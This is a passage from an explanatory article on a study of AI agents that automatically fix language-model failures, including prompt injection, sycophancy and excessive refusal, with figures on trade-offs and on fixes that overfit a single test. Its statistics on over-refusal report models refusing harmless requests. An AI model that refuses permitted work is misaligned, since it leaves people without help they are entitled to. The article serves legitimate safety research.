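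Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five tests of the same failure, which favours even progress. Closing 80% of the gap to a perfect result on one test and 5% on another gives a score of 20%, while closing 40% on both gives 40%. For each failure, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents hadn't seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

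Using several tests was important. When agents worked with only one test for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second test, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

In their main runs, Chen and colleagues didn't check whether a fix for one failure worsened any of the other nine. They acknowledge that a new failure could have appeared without affecting the score. They did test general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and rejected any method that caused a statistically clear decline.

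This check could miss quite large losses, because a method usually passed unless the instruction-following score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. That score fell in all ten reported models, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The tests weren't independent, since they used the same prompts and some of the same starting models, but the pattern still suggests a real decline. Anthropic's summary that the fixes work "without degrading capabilities" seems too strong.

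### When the fixes combined well

Chen and colleagues also ran two larger experiments in which the agents worked on ten failures at once, from a partly different list. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. After each attempt, an automated auditor rated the model in 548 difficult conversations. Under the rules, an attempt failed if it significantly worsened any of the ten failures, made the model refuse too much, or reduced its general ability.

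On the smaller model, 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten measures, as did 141 of 227 on the larger one. Other attempts made some measures worse, including 135 that made the smaller model more likely to help with harmful activities. But most declines were slight, and only two attempts on the smaller model and none on the larger one broke the rule against significantly worsening a failure.

This is good evidence that reducing one of these failures doesn't have to worsen another. It doesn't show that fixes developed separately would combine equally well, because the agents had all ten scores to guide them. The experiment is closer to Mao's joint planning of every aircraft's path than to separate resolvers working on pairs of aircraft.

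The trade-off appeared among the rejected attempts on the smaller model, where 69 of the 73 had made it refuse too much. The table compares the best accepted attempt with the highest-scoring rejected one, giving the percentage of the possible improvement each achieved.

| Measure | Best accepted | Highest-scoring rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
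| Misinformation | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |
| Excessive refusal, from 1 (none) to 10 | 1.047 | 1.871 |

The original model's refusal score was 1.011. Even an average of 1.9 could mean that the model flatly refused harmless requests in one conversation in ten and behaved perfectly in the rest. The auditor scored refusals in the same difficult conversations and had no separate set of everyday questions, so the test could have missed some unnecessary refusals in ordinary use.

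In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could again see all ten failures and had rules against side effects. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on the safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Joint testing therefore seems practical for large models, at least for failures that developers already know how to measure.

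### Failures that nobody has listed

Fixing a machine-learning model differs from resolving an aircraft conflict in what there is to check. A resolver can test a climb against a list of aircraft with known positions and levels. The list may be incomplete, but designers know that any missing item would be another aircraft, and the same definition of a conflict applies to every pair of aircraft.

Nobody has a full list of a model's possible failures. Chen and colleagues expected that their models might refuse too much and wrote a test for it, so they could reject the ones that did. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that standard tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those shortcuts can push the model towards unknown ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly warns that automated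 safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. Alavi points out that two explanations can fit the training data equally well but imply that different clues will remain reliable elsewhere. Alavi's method can put an upper limit on a model's error rate, but only for the kinds of change on its list.

Automated repair of computer code has the same weakness when it relies on tests. Suppose a program crashes whenever a temperature sensor sends no reading, and a repair tool replaces the missing value with zero. The crash disappears and the test passes, but another part of the program now includes the zero in an average. Only a test for missing readings in that average would catch the new fault. *Talos* (2017) describes a tool that automatically disables vulnerable code until a proper patch is ready. One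 objective of its design is to avoid introducing new bugs or vulnerabilities, but that doesn't establish how often the tool introduces them.

Developers could partly address this by withholding tests for some unrelated failures while they develop a fix, then running those tests only on the finished model. If several of these failures got worse, others that nobody had thought to test for might well have worsened too. Good results would be less informative, because the withheld tests would still cover only failures that someone had imagined. Unlike a resolver with a conflict two minutes away, developers can test a model for weeks before anyone uses it.
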